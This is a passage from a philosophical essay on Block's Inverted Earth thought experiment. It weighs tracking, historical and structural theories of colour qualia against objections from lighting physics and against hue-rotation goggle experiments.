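Lalor (1999), in *Intentionality and Qualia*, offers something closer to direct evidence for DIFFERENT. He holds that perceptual systems adjust to their surroundings and that the quality of experience changes as they do. Surgeons sometimes repair a damaged finger with nerve tissue from the thigh. Just after the operation, patients feel a pinprick on the fingertip at the first knuckle, but over time they come to feel it at the fingertip. The macula, a spot on the retina, yellows with age and alters the signals that reach the brain, yet people notice no change in colours. Some subjects who wore goggles that inverted the visual field adapted so thoroughly that they no longer thought of it as upside down. Lalor argues that, by the same process, tomatoes on Inverted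 Earth would come to look green to the traveller, because they are green.

These cases suggest that quality can follow the outside world when the signals change and give the nervous system something to adjust to. A patient who sees the pin at her fingertip but feels it at her knuckle has evidence of a mismatch. The traveller has no such evidence, because the effects of the lenses and the planet cancel out from the start. Nothing prompts her brain to adapt, and if it did adapt, an internalist could explain the new qualities by the changes in her brain. So Bartlett's complaint still stands against causal covariation. The theory has some general support, but no one has produced evidence for the particular verdict that sets it apart from its rivals.

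### Creatures without a history

Dretske does not have to explain a transition or settle the dispute about memory, because on his theory the traveller's experiences never change. His theory has difficulty with creatures that have the wrong history or none.

The standard example is Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being that forms by chance in a swamp. It walks and talks as we do, but it has no ancestors, so natural selection has given its inner states no functions. If quality depends on such functions, Swampman has no experiences. Dretske accepts this, but according to Macpherson, most philosophers would take it as proof that the theory is false.

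Tye first tried a mixed theory in which evolution fixes the content of experience for creatures that evolved, and present causes fix it for creatures like Swampman. Block replied that Swampman can go to Inverted Earth too. His experiences would then shift in content without any noticeable change in quality, and the original argument would apply again. Under Tye's later theory, the lenses count as interference for Swampman just as they do for us, so his experience of the sky stays blue in content and quality. Jeff Speaks, in a 2009 course handout, asks what happens if the copy comes into existence on Inverted Earth with the lenses already in its eyes. No one has interfered with this creature, and it has always seen through the lenses, so it is far from obvious why its "optimal" circumstances should exclude them.

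Lalor objects that Dretske's theory is also too rigid. If a green-detector can acquire its function through evolution, why couldn't it later become a red-detector through adaptation? Dretske can allow for change over many generations. Suppose that the traveller's descendants inherited corneas like Len's and lived on Inverted Earth for a million years. Selection would presumably give B the function of indicating yellow, but for some generations its function would be neither clearly the old one nor clearly the new one. The question about the halfway stage therefore arises again on a longer timescale. It is less troubling there because nobody lives through the whole change, but the historical theorist still has to say what the sky looked like to those intermediate generations.

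### What she sees and what she believes

Dretske and Tye hold that the traveller's experiences keep their content, but they also accept the usual externalist view of words and beliefs, on which hers come to match those of her neighbours. Macpherson shows that this combination has the strange result that the traveller ends up completely wrong about her own present experience, even while attending to it in good light. After forty years on Inverted Earth she says, "The sky is blue, and it looks blue to me." By then she means yellow when she says "blue". She is right that the sky is yellow, but she also believes that it *looks* yellow to her, and on this theory it looks blue.

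A tracking theorist could reply that she is describing her experience indirectly. Perhaps "it looks blue to me" means only that she is having the kind of experience that blue things usually cause in her. This would make her remark true, since she means yellow by "blue". Macpherson tests the idea with a person in a room where everything runs quickly through the colours of the rainbow, while a succession of lenses keeps each object looking the colour it always did. She stays in touch with the outside world by radio, so her words keep their ordinary meanings. A tomato in the room looks red to her, and surely she is right when she says so. But if she meant that red things usually cause this experience in her, she would be wrong after long enough in the room, because by then things of every colour would cause it equally often.

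A traveller who grew up on Earth could still describe her experience correctly if her colour words kept the meaning they had when she first learned to speak. But a traveller who made the journey as a baby, after her visual system had acquired its functions but before she had learned any words, would learn "blue" from people who use it for yellow. She would be wrong about her experience for the rest of her life.

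In *On the Asymmetry between Twin Earth and Inverted Earth*, Benbaji (2017) denies that the content of the traveller's experiences or colour words changes. A newcomer to Twin Earth can see the liquid in its lakes, even though she takes it for water, but a newcomer to Inverted Earth can't see the colours of things because she is wearing inverting lenses. Benbaji finds it implausible that time alone could change this. If it can't, Block lacks the change in content that he contrasts with the constant quality, and the traveller's beliefs about how things look also remain correct.

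The comparison with Twin Earth is a good one, and it shows how much Block borrows from a case without lenses. But Len is a problem for this argument. His corneas do to light exactly what the lenses do, and it would be arbitrary to say that he has never seen a colour. So if the traveller can't see colours, the reason must be that the lenses were added to eyes that developed or evolved without them, rather than the inversion itself. This again raises the question of why an eye's history should matter so much. The paper seems to have drawn little published response. Its record in PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists no later works that cite it.

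Macpherson thinks the only satisfactory option for a representationalist who is an externalist about experience is to say that colour beliefs get their content from colour experiences. The traveller would then still believe that the sky is blue, which is false, and that it looks blue to her, which is true. Macpherson sees a serious drawback in this option, because it means giving up Putnam's and Tyler Burge's reasons for externalism about thoughts, which appeal to the thinker's present surroundings and to how her community uses words.

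Bain adopts this option but disputes its supposed drawback. A person can get her colour concepts from experience and still rely on chemists for her concept of water. The two can be treated differently because a liquid could look and taste exactly like water in the best conditions and be something else, but it makes little sense to suppose that a surface could look red in the best conditions and be only fake red. People blind from birth also don't seem able to acquire a sighted person's concept of red just by deferring to others about the word. Speaks similarly points out that Putnam and Burge claimed only that the contents of *some* mental states depend on the surroundings, not that all contents do so in the same way.

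Covariation theorists need the same account of belief. If neighbours fix the content of the traveller's colour beliefs while usual causes fix the content of her experiences, the two may not change together. Bain imagines her on an Inverted Earth with no inhabitants. After fifty years her experiences would represent the sky as yellow, but with no neighbours to defer to, she might still believe that it looked blue. If her beliefs take their content from her experiences, both change together even there.

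If Dretske adopted the same account, neither would change. The traveller would spend fifty years among people who agree with what she says about the sky, but she would never share their belief about its colour. If she is trying to speak the local language, her sentence "the sky is blue" may be true, because "blue" means yellow there, even though the belief that leads her to say it is false.

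## Can quality depend on position among other qualities?

A tracking theory assigns an outside colour to each inner state separately. Berger and Brown point out in *Rosenthal's Representationalism* that this allows for a creature that can see only one colour. Position theorists think such a creature could not have the reddish quality, because a quality is reddish only by being close to the orange one and far from the green one. To apply this idea to the traveller, we need a way to find where each of her qualities lies among the others.

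### Mapping what a person can tell apart

The smallest unit on such a map is the just noticeable difference. In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, Rosenthal (2025) explains that two stimuli, such as patches of colour or musical notes, are just noticeably different for a person if she can tell that they differ but would take them to be the same if they were physically any closer. People's answers vary, so experimenters repeat the comparison and look for a set success rate, sometimes 50%, sometimes higher.

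According to *Neurophenomenal structuralism* (Lyre 2022), people can tell two weights apart if they differ by about 2%, so they can distinguish 50 grams from 51, but 100 grams only from 102. At that rate, there are about 35 noticeable steps between 100 and 200 grams and only about 20 between 200 and 300, so the first pair is farther apart on the map, where distance is measured in noticeable steps.

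To map colours in this way, an experimenter would start from one patch, find the patches that a person can just tell apart from it, and repeat the procedure from each of those. The map would end where a further change produced something the person couldn't see at all. Strictly speaking, each map describes one person at one time, because people differ in what they can tell apart and the same person varies from day to day.

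Two things can each match a third without matching each other. A 50-gram weight feels the same as a 50.7-gram weight, and that feels the same as a 51.4-gram weight, but the first and third feel different. The same thing happens with colours, so Rosenthal treats a place on the map as a tiny region that can overlap with its neighbours rather than as a point.

Mapping all the colours one step at a time would take far too long, so researchers show people three samples and ask whether the first is more like the second or the third. A technique called multidimensional scaling then looks for an arrangement of points in which more similar samples are closer together. Suppose someone judges each of the four pure hues to be more like its two neighbours on the hue circle than like its opposite. No arrangement on a straight line fits these judgements. The hues at the two ends would have to be opposites,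 which would leave the other pair of opposites in the middle, each closer to its opposite than to one of its neighbours on the circle. In two dimensions, a square fits. Researchers can therefore use the technique to find how many dimensions the judgements need, but not what those dimensions are.

Lyre thinks we need similarity judgements, because just noticeable differences only compare two stimuli at a time and don't put experiences in order. Rosenthal replies that the number of just noticeable steps between two stimuli already measures how similar they are. He distrusts direct judgements of similarity except in easy cases. Orange is clearly more like red than green, but it is hard to say whether red is more like turquoise or forest green.

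### Rosenthal's mental qualities

All this maps the stimuli that a person can tell apart. Rosenthal gets from stimuli to qualities by arguing that if she can distinguish two stimuli, they must produce different qualities in her. A complete map of the stimuli is therefore also a map of her qualities. He prefers this to asking people about their qualities directly, because an experimenter can control which patch a person sees but not which quality it produces. In the experiments he cites, people were slower and less accurate when matching how colours looked to them than when matching the colours of the objects themselves.

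For Rosenthal, the mental quality of red is the property of a visual state that enables someone to tell red things from things of barely different colours. He also says that this quality represents red. Berger and Brown state the rule that a visual state represents a colour if the state's place among visual states corresponds to the colour's place among the colours the perceiver can distinguish. On this theory, a quality's position depends partly on things outside the perceiver, because the map of qualities takes its places from the map of distinguishable colours, where each place belongs to a kind of physical stimulus.

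Berger and Brown call the theory holistic, meaning that each quality depends on its relations to the others in the space. Rosenthal rejects the label, at least if it means that a quality depends on its similarity to every other quality. He thinks similarity to its immediate neighbours is enough.

Rosenthal's paper does not discuss Inverted Earth, so we must derive the verdict from his method. Suppose experimenters test the traveller there with her lenses in. State B, which Earth's blue sky used to cause in her, now enables her to tell yellow patches from slightly greener or more orange ones. By Rosenthal's definition, B now has the yellow mental quality, so the verdict is DIFFERENT. The verdict would hold from her first morning there, because the test depends on what she can tell apart now, not on how long she has been there.

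That can't be quite right, because the same test would give the wrong result for Abe, the man on Earth who put in inverting lenses a moment ago. A banana puts Abe in state B, which now enables him to pick out yellow things, so by this test the banana should look yellow to him, but it looks blue.

Rosenthal could avoid this result. He accepts that a stimulus sometimes produces a quality that doesn't match it, as when a grey banana looks yellowish because people remember bananas as yellow. He says experimenters can exclude such effects from their tests. If the lenses count as a similar distortion, the experimenters should remove them before testing the traveller. B will then pick out blue patches, and the verdict is SAME. If fifty years of wearing the lenses make them part of her normal vision, they should stay in, and the verdict is DIFFERENT. Rosenthal therefore faces the same question as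 the tracking theorists about which circumstances count, and he gives no rule for lenses.

So far "quality" has meant what an experience is like for the person who has it, but Rosenthal's mental qualities can occur unconsciously. He cites Diana Raffman's description of people who judged two very similar colours to be identical, yet responded to the difference when they had to match colours. He concludes that their mental qualities differed in a way they were not aware of. On his theory, a visual state is conscious only if the person also has a suitable thought that she is in it, and this "higher-order" thought determines what the experience is like for her.

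Berger and Brown argue that the content of these thoughts depends on what is inside the thinker, so two people with the same higher-order thoughts have experiences that feel the same. That implies SAME for the traveller's felt quality, even if her mental quality has changed. Rosenthal's own paper is harder to classify. He describes the reddish appearance as the way things seem when one sees something red, which again ties it to the external world. But he treats sincere reports as the best evidence of how things seem, and the traveller sincerely reports no change. Overall, his theory of consciousness seems to favour SAME, though whether her mental quality has changed remains open to dispute. Byrne, in *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, denies that there are any mental qualities as Rosenthal conceives of them.

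### Clark and Lyre leave the stimuli out

Rosenthal developed his view alongside a similar one by the philosopher Austen Clark, but they disagree about the role of stimuli in defining qualities. Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, insists that a definition of a quality should "mention no stimuli". In a passage that Lyre quotes, he suggests that orange could at best be defined as a reddish yellow, equally similar to red and yellow, and closer to both than to turquoise. Red and yellow would be defined in a similar way, so each quality gets its identity from its relations to the others. Clark concludes that qualities seem intrinsic, belonging to each experience on its own, but are not.

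Clark's account doesn't have to depend on what people say about their experiences. He borrows W. V. Quine's proposal to measure similarity by training. If an animal learns to respond to one colour and then also responds to a second but not to a third, the first is more similar to the second than to the third for that animal. Rosenthal objects that the results would almost certainly vary with the response the animal had learned. Whichever method is best, the lenses and the planet leave all the traveller's qualities as similar to one another as before. If a definition mentions only those similarities, the verdict is SAME.

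Lyre accepts Clark's view of qualities and adds a claim about the brain. He defends two assumptions:

1. An experience's place in the structure of all possible experiences of its kind fully determines which experience it is.
2. The structure of the brain's activity mirrors that structure of experience.

By mirroring he means that relations between brain states correspond to relations between experiences, as distances on a road map correspond to distances on the ground. Each brain state corresponds to only one experience, though several brain states can correspond to the same one. The traveller's brain is in the same state under the yellow sky as it was under the blue one, so her experience has the same quality, and the verdict is SAME. Lyre mentions Inverted Earth only in passing, but he says his theory concerns the relation between experience and the brain, not the relation of either to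 the outside world.

Unlike Block, Lyre doesn't separate quality from content. He takes the specific content of an experience to be its place in the structure, so on his theory that content also stays the same on Inverted Earth. Only the matching between outside colours and places in the structure changes.

He does expect qualities to change when the structure changes. People with red-green colour blindness should experience every colour differently from other people, including blue and yellow, because their whole pattern is different. He also gives the example of people losing the highest notes as they age. The highest notes they can still hear come to sound very high, though the same notes sounded merely high when they were young. They seldom notice, because the whole range has shifted rather than any single note. An internalist can accept this unnoticed change of quality because the ears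 and the range have changed, but nothing comparable happens to the traveller.

### The same pattern with different colours in it

"Position" can therefore mean two things. In Rosenthal's theory, a position is tied to the stimuli that occupy it, so state B has the place of blue because it enables the perceiver to pick out blue things. For Clark and Lyre, a position is a place in a pattern described without naming the stimuli, and B has its place because of its distances from the perceiver's other states.

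The two readings can lead to different conclusions about the same perceivers. Suppose one perceiver has four colour states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, arranged in a ring. In this invented example, *a* and *b* are 10 noticeable steps apart, *b* and *c* are 8, *c* and *d* are 11, and *d* and *a* are 14. A second perceiver has the same states and distances but wears inverting lenses.

| Inner state | Steps to its neighbours | Colour that produces it, no lenses | Colour that produces it, with lenses |
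|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 10 and 14 | red | green |
| *b* | 10 and 8 | yellow | blue |
| *c* | 8 and 11 | green | red |
| *d* | 11 and 14 | blue | yellow |

In the bare pattern, *a* has the same position in both perceivers, since it is the only state that is 10 steps from one neighbour and 14 from the other. If position is tied to stimuli and the lenses count as part of normal vision, *a* has the place of red in the first perceiver and the place of green in the second. So a bare-pattern theorist says *a* has the same quality in both perceivers, while Rosenthal would say the qualities differ.

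Neither perceiver could discover the difference by comparing her own states, but an experimenter with labelled paints could. The first perceiver can distinguish 8 steps between yellow and green. The second can distinguish 14, because yellow and green produce *d* and *a* in her.

If the distances were all equal, the bare pattern couldn't distinguish *a* from *c*, just as position in the simple hue circle doesn't distinguish red from green. Lyre gives the example of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 metres, where the lengths alone identify each corner, and contrasts it with an equilateral triangle, where they don't. Rosenthal concludes that the qualities on the two sides of a symmetrical quality space would be identical. That is hard to accept for a creature that can see red and green side by side and tell them apart. A bare-pattern theorist could say instead that two qualities fit the same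 description, like the two ends of an unmarked stick, but then he couldn't say which of them a given perceiver has when she looks at a tomato. Human colour space is asymmetrical enough to avoid the problem.

It is also unclear whether the pattern should include remembered colours. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Inverted Spectrum* (Schoettle, 2009) describes a man called Perry. Every morning, aliens either install a device on his optic nerves that inverts the colour signals or remove the one they installed the day before. After many years, red no longer suggests danger to him, green no longer suggests plants, and he has stopped using words like "blue". Every morning he says that the colours of things have switched again. Schoettle argues that Perry could be built so that the same physical description would fit him on consecutive days, even though the sky looks different to him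 each day.

The bare pattern is the same on each day taken separately, which suggests that the qualities are the same too, but Perry says they differ. A position theorist can agree with him by including relations across time, since today's sky looks different from the sky Perry remembers from yesterday. Schoettle takes a more radical view, which he finds in the logical positivists Hans Reichenbach and Rudolf Carnap. On this view, judging that something is blue is only classifying it with other blue things, and there is no further blueness to grasp. Including memory does not change the verdict on the traveller, because she, unlike Perry, remembers the old sky as looking just like the new one. Her relations across time are therefore the same as if she had stayed at home.

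### The same colour outside, a different pattern inside

Inverted Earth keeps the inner states the same and changes the colours outside. The philosopher Adam Pautz argues against tracking theories with cases that do the reverse. Suppose two species eat the same berries, which have a certain reflectance (the proportion of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength). In each species, this reflectance regularly produces a particular inner state, which helps the animals find food. But the two species process the signals from their eyes differently. In the first, the state is related to the animals' other inner states as a pure blue would be to other colours, and in the second, as a purple would be. Only the second species therefore sees a likeness between the berries and red flowers.

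Both species track the same reflectance, and neither seems to be making a mistake, so a simple tracking theory implies that the berries give them the same quality. Pautz finds it much more plausible that they have different qualities, since their brains respond differently and they find the berries similar to different things. On the bare-pattern reading, the qualities do differ, because the two states have different positions. On Rosenthal's reading, they differ only if the two species differ in what they can tell apart. If both could distinguish exactly the same reflectances, with the same number of steps between them, his method would give them the same map, because the map doesn't record whether a hue is pure or mixed.

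Pautz's second argument concerns the whole structure of colour. Similar reflectances often don't go with similar qualities, though we would expect them to if qualities depended only on the reflectances that states track. An orange surface looks both reddish and yellowish, but nothing in its reflectance curve marks it as a mixture. Light provides simpler examples. Lyre points out that violet and red are at opposite ends of the rainbow but close together on the hue circle. A mixture of red light at 620 nanometres and green light at 530 looks the same as yellow light at 580, though the two are physically quite different.

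The brain may be a better match. Lyre cites a 2009 study by Brouwer and Heeger, who found that patterns of activity in V4, a region of the visual cortex, reflected the similarities between colours. This is evidence for his second assumption, but it doesn't prove that the pattern makes the qualities what they are, since a tracking theorist would also expect some brain activity to accompany our judgements of similarity.

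An externalist can reply that each colour is a broad type of reflectance rather than an individual one. These types group reflectances by how much light they send to each of the eye's three kinds of receptor. Alex Byrne and David Hilbert have defended a view like this. Roughly, a surface is reddish to the extent that it reflects more long-wavelength than middle-wavelength light, and bluish to the extent that it reflects relatively more short-wavelength light. A purple surface does both, so it really has something in common with a red one. Surfaces belong to these types whether or not anyone is looking, though the types may seem arbitrary to a physicist.

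The same reply applies to the berries, because a single reflectance can belong to more than one type. Perhaps the two species group reflectances differently, so the first represents the berries as purely bluish and the second as partly reddish. Both would then be right, and their experiences would have different qualities because they represented different properties.

This is a reasonable answer, but it gives up some of the simplicity of tracking theories. To tell which type a state represents, we have to know how the animal's nervous system groups reflectances and which other states are similar to this one. The externalist can still say that the quality depends on a property of the berry, but which property that is depends partly on the pattern inside the animal.

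### Are relations enough?

A more general objection to position theories goes back to the mathematician Max Newman. In 1927 Bertrand Russell claimed that we can know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied a year later that this would amount to knowing almost nothing. In any large enough collection of things, one can find relations that have whatever structure one likes. So if we learn only that a collection has a certain structure, we learn only how many things it contains.

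Four towns around a lake could be 10, 8, 11 and 14 kilometres apart by road, which would give them the same pattern as the four colour states *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Nobody thinks that the first town has a reddish quality. So a position theorist has to say what kind of relations hold between the colour states, or what kind of things the states are.

Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, writing that he had always assumed we can directly perceive some relations in space and time. Lyre builds his own answer on this. The nervous system turns light, pressure and chemicals into nerve impulses, so the brain does not receive the original causes. But some relations in space and time are preserved. If someone taps you on the wrist and then on the elbow, the taps activate nerve fibres in different places, and the impulses arrive in the same order as the taps. This provides a first link between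 the pattern in the nervous system and the outside world.

The other links come from the overlap between the senses. We can feel a sugar cube's shape on the tongue as well as taste its sweetness. We can hear a deep bass note and feel it in the stomach, and a black surface in the sun looks dark and feels hot. Lyre argues that such links connect the whole system of sensory states, including non-spatial ones such as colours, to the world.

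This distinguishes the brain's colour map from four towns around a lake, but it does less to explain why one place on the map is reddish and another greenish. Lyre argues against inverted colours partly from these overlaps: dark objects heat up more in sunlight, so someone whose experiences of light and dark were swapped would find her sight and touch in conflict. Swapping red and green while leaving light and dark alone would cause no such conflict, so the asymmetry of colour space is a better argument against that kind of swap.

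The answer is also compatible with the verdict of SAME. It relies on links to the outside world, but only on ones that work the same way on both planets. Taps still arrive in order on Inverted Earth, and dark stones still get hot in the sun because Block left black and white unchanged.

Lyre admits that he cannot refute the view that a quality has a nature of its own beyond all its relations. He thinks this view cannot explain why orange is between red and yellow, but a defender could answer that the order follows from the qualities' own natures, as it does with heights. A height of 180 centimetres is between 170 and 190, yet each person has their height independently of anyone else's. If qualities are like that, a quality's position would reliably identify it but wouldn't make it the quality it is.

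## Would a human visual system stay the same inside?

Block, Lyre and the tracking theorists disagree about how the yellow sky looks to the traveller, but they all assume that it puts her brain in the same state as Earth's blue sky did. For that to be true, the lenses must exactly undo the planet's recolouring. This is easy to imagine for one pepper in plain daylight, but much harder for a planet with sunsets, shadows and lamps, and for a visual system that adjusts to whatever reaches it.

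### Sunsets and reflections

In his notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Byrne takes an example from Myin's *Color and the duplication assumption* (2001). Green objects tend to look darker in reddish light, so in such light a green pepper on Inverted Earth would look darker to the traveller than a red one did at home.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose a red pepper reflects 80% of the red light that reaches it and 10% of the green and blue, while a green pepper reflects 80% of the green and 10% of the red and blue. The lenses swap red and green. Daylight has 100 units of each colour, and sunset light has 100 of red, 50 of green and 50 of blue.

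| Red, green and blue light reaching the back of the eye | Daylight | Sunset |
|---|---|---|
| Red pepper on Earth | (80, 10, 10) | (80, 5, 5) |
| Green pepper on Inverted Earth, through the lenses | (80, 10, 10) | (40, 10, 5) |
| White plate on Earth | (100, 100, 100) | (100, 50, 50) |
| White plate on Inverted Earth, through the lenses | (100, 100, 100) | (50, 100, 50) |

In daylight the match with Earth is perfect. At sunset the traveller gets only half as much red from the pepper as she would on Earth, and the white plate, which Block leaves white, has a green tinge instead of a pink one. She would probably notice the difference, for example when snow looked green on a winter evening.

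Block could repair this by inverting the light too, so that sunsets on his planet are green. If the light had 100 units of green and 50 each of red and blue, the figures for the pepper and the plate would be right again. But light is harder to recolour than paint. Iron in a forge glows red because of its temperature, and changing that colour would mean changing the laws of physics. Two painted surfaces can also match exactly in one light and differ in another, so paints that suited the lenses at noon might not suit them under a lamp.

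Objects also light one another. A white card next to a magenta one looks pink near the join. Exchanging red and green preserves this effect, because a green pepper casts a green tinge on the plate beside it and the lenses turn the tinge red. The problem comes from exchanging yellow and blue. Suppose a banana reflects 80% of red light, 70% of green and 10% of blue, and its blue counterpart reflects 10%, 20% and 80%. In daylight, light that bounces off the red pepper and then the banana contains 64 units of red and very little else, so the banana has a strong reddish glow on that side. On Inverted Earth, light that bounces off the green pepper and then the blue banana contains only 16 units of green and 8 of blue, because a blue surface absorbs most green light. The lenses cannot restore the missing glow, since they would have to treat this light differently from identical light that came straight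 from a dark object.

It is also hard to say what the inversion is. The lenses act on light, but the hue circle, which defines "opposite", arranges colours by how they look. How a surface looks depends on its surroundings as well as on the light it reflects. For example, a grey stone on red soil looks slightly green. If the builders of Inverted Earth chose the opposite of that apparent colour, they would paint the stone slightly red. The green soil around it would make it look redder still, and through the lenses the traveller would see a greener stone than she remembers. They would do better to leave the stone grey, because the green soil would already make it look slightly red. People with normal sight also disagree about which light is pure green, so lenses that turned one person's pure yellow into her pure blue might not do the same for someone else.

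This last problem is less serious for Block than the others. He needs the lenses to give the traveller what her bare eyes received on Earth, but he does not need the planet's colours to be exact opposites of Earth's. The sky in Harman's version is orange, and this does not weaken his argument.

### Black, white and the lightness of yellow

The philosopher Justin Broackes argues that black and white could not change places, because they relate differently to illumination, shadow and visibility. For instance, a lamp makes its surroundings lighter, but nothing emits darkness.

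In *Visual Adaptation to a Negative, Brightness-Reversed World* (1992), the psychologist Stuart Anstis describes looking at everything through a video camera that swapped light and dark. Discover's *The Vision Thing* reports that he saw nothing in positive for three days. When he held his hands near his chest, their shadow looked like a glow, as if he had luminous paint on his palms. The highlights on his fingernails became black dots. When he rolled a shiny marble with his fingertip, its highlight, now a dark spot, stayed where it was. On an evening walk, he mistook the street lamps for black smudges spraying paint and at first thought it was still daytime.

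If the lenses had also swapped black and white, recolouring the objects would have made the chairs and walls look normal to the traveller, but not the shadows or the lamps. This is presumably why Block leaves black and white unchanged.

Broackes's second argument concerns the colours that Block does exchange. The most vivid yellow is light and the most vivid blue is dark, so Broackes concludes that yellow and blue could not be reversed unless light and dark could be too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar point from the vision scientist Stephen Palmer, who found three inversions of human colour space that respect the lightness of vivid yellow. One exchanges only red and green. The other two exchange yellow with blue and also black with white.

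Perhaps Block could settle for a rougher exchange of colours that keeps each object's lightness the same. Lemons on Inverted Earth would then be pale blue, and navy trousers would be brown, which is a dark yellow. The lenses could still reverse each change, even though these colours aren't true opposites. The sky is the easiest case because it is already a light, fairly pale blue, and many yellows are light and pale.

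### Can the inside stay fixed while the world changes?

The objections so far concern particular colours and lights. Susan Hurley questioned a more general assumption, the "Duplication Assumption", that two creatures could be identical inside and function in exactly the same way even if one of them lived in systematically distorted surroundings. She doubted this for spatial distortions. Suppose the traveller went to a mirror-image planet with lenses that exchanged left and right. A cup on her right would look as if it were on her left, so her brain would send the usual command for reaching left, and her hand would move away from the cup. To keep her from noticing, the scientists would also have to cross the nerves to her muscles and adjust her eye movements.

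Hurley thought that colour raised no such difficulty, presumably because colours are not directions in which a body can move. Myin disagrees. He argues that the assumption makes even less sense for lightness than for some of the spatial cases, partly because of movement and partly because black and white differ physically. He extends the argument to hue.

The pupil shows how movement matters to this question. Normally a bright image makes the pupil narrow, which dims the image. If lenses behind the pupil exchanged light and dark, a narrower pupil would make the image brighter, which would narrow the pupil further. So the same nervous system would behave quite differently, even if every object had been repainted to suit the lenses. Exchanging red and green at equal brightness would create no such loop, so I find Myin's case for lightness easier to accept than its extension to hue. He also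 wants a broader view of the physical basis of colour perception. If that basis includes a perceiver's interactions with lit surfaces as well as her brain, nobody could keep it the same while changing the planet.

Block's general reply to objections from human biology is that creatures very like us would serve his argument just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he applied this reply to the asymmetry of human colour space in 1999, before Myin's paper. People readily name light red ("pink") but not light green, perhaps because of our genes. Other people with much the same visual experience might find both equally natural to name, and we might even be able to engineer such people.

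This works well for facts about the perceiver but less well for facts about light, because shadows are dark and hot iron is red whoever is looking. Block would have to change the planet as well as the species, perhaps to one with matt objects, set far apart, under an overcast sky that never changes colour. I see no contradiction in such a place. But we know less about what to expect of its inhabitants than of a girl from Earth, and Block relied on our confidence about the girl.

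### People who lived with swapped colours

No ordinary lens could do what Block's lenses do, because tinted glass only removes light and can't turn green light red. A camera and a screen can produce the sensor swap, but the wearer stays on Earth instead of travelling to Inverted Earth, so their visual system has a mismatch to adapt to and the traveller's does not.

In *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum* (2015), Grush, Jaswal and colleagues reported what they believed was the first study of this kind. They fixed a small camera and screen goggles to a bicycle helmet, sealed the goggles against the wearer's face, and used a laptop to rotate every hue by 120 degrees. Red things looked blue, blue things looked green and green things looked red. This corresponds to moving a pixel's three numbers round by one place, so the tomato's (200, 40, 30) becomes (40, 30, 200).

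There were only two subjects, and both were authors. One, RG, wore the equipment in several sessions of a few hours each day for a week. The other, JK, wore it for six days without a break, slept in a blindfold and showered in the dark.

At first both men lost colour constancy, the ability to see an object as keeping its colour when the light changes. RG normally noticed no difference when he switched on his office light during the day. Now everything in the room changed hue, and he spent several minutes flicking the switch. A wooden block changed colour as he turned it in his hand. Both men regained constancy within a few days. When JK finally took the goggles off, he had lost constancy for ordinary colours, and it took a few hours to return. RG, who had been switching back and forth, kept it in both conditions.

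Neither man's perception of hue adapted. Stop signs went on looking blue to them, the sky green and broccoli red. Twice near the end, JK panicked because everything suddenly looked normal and he thought the equipment had stopped working. He then looked at his hand, saw that it was purple, and concluded that the goggles were fine. His hands still looked purple, although he had got used to the colour.

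Several tests looked for less obvious changes:

- **Remembered colours.** People who adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey usually make it slightly blue, as if to cancel a yellow that they expect. JK's settings were on average 3.5% towards the opposite colour before the experiment and only 0.5% afterwards. They shifted even for objects such as fire engines that he had not seen through the goggles. Perhaps he was learning new typical colours, or perhaps the old associations were just weakening.
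- **Colour words.** JK named the colour of printed words that sometimes spelled a different colour. The test found no significant sign that "red" now meant the blue-looking things to him. Both men could quickly pick up the right block when asked, but it still felt like translating.
- **Food and faces.** The swap made appetising dishes look awful. Their average rating fell by about three standard deviations, and roughly half of that came back by the end. Ratings of attractive people fell much less and recovered almost completely.

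Grush and colleagues call the work a pilot study, and they did not test constancy under controlled conditions. The study was partly a test of Alva Noë's enactive theory, which holds that seeing a colour depends on practical knowledge of how the appearance of things changes as we move around them or the light shifts. Red surfaces keep their own pattern of change through the goggles, so on this theory they should come to look red again. They did not come to look red, although the same patterns were apparently enough to restore constancy.

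The result also counts against Lalor's expectation that qualities will adapt to match the outside world, but not decisively. Six days is short compared with fifty years, and a causal covariation theorist would not expect wearing the goggles to count as the usual condition so soon. Bare-pattern theorists such as Clark and Lyre can explain the result more easily. The swap changed which objects caused which inner states, but it need not have changed how those states were related to one another, so these theorists would expect tomatoes to look blue and keep looking blue. Block would expect the same, so the experiment doesn't help us choose between his view and theirs.

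Dennett would question the whole description. If a colour quality is nothing more than a person's reactions and discriminations, then JK was already partway to seeing tomatoes as red, since his appetite and expectations had begun to change. Yet he still judged at a glance that his hand was purple. Anyone who shares Dennett's view has to explain why this judgement lagged so far behind his other reactions, though it might have caught up with more time.

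A newer study does not rely on two authors' reports, but it was much shorter. Konakanchi, Bosten and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation of perceptual experience in hue-rotated Altered Reality*, had people go about everyday activities for four hours in a headset that rotated hues by 120 or 240 degrees. Before and afterwards, participants picked out the yellow and the blue that looked pure to them, and in one experiment they also sorted coloured chips under different lights. None of these judgements shifted. In the second experiment, the evidence on pure hues favoured "no change" by more than 100 to 1. However, participants did these tests in a dark room with the headset off, so someone like RG, who developed a separate way of seeing for the goggles and kept his ordinary one, might have given the same answers before and after.

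As people adapt to tinted glasses, the colour they see in a particular mixture of light can change within an hour, whereas swapped hues seem to stay swapped for days. *Visual mode switching learned through repeated adaptation to color* describes observers who wore strongly red glasses for five one-hour sessions, with an hour's break between them. The paper notes that the dominant tint fades in such conditions and the world looks normal again. With practice, the observers also began to adjust as soon as they put the glasses on.

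The difference makes sense if the visual system adapts by adjusting the strength of the signal from each of the eye's three kinds of receptor. Red glasses weaken some signals more than others, and the visual system can largely correct this by strengthening the weak ones. But changing the strength of the signals cannot undo a swap between two of them. A rotation of hues also leaves greys grey, so there is no overall tint to fade. That may be why the participants in the headset did not adapt, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

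### How close does the match have to be?

Adaptation would compensate for some of the lenses' faults. If they gave everything a slight pink cast, the traveller would probably stop seeing it within hours. But adaptation would not restore the glow on the side of a banana or stop the snow from turning green at dusk. Her visual system would also be constantly adjusting, as it would have on Earth, so her brain at sixty-five would not be in exactly the same state as at fifteen.

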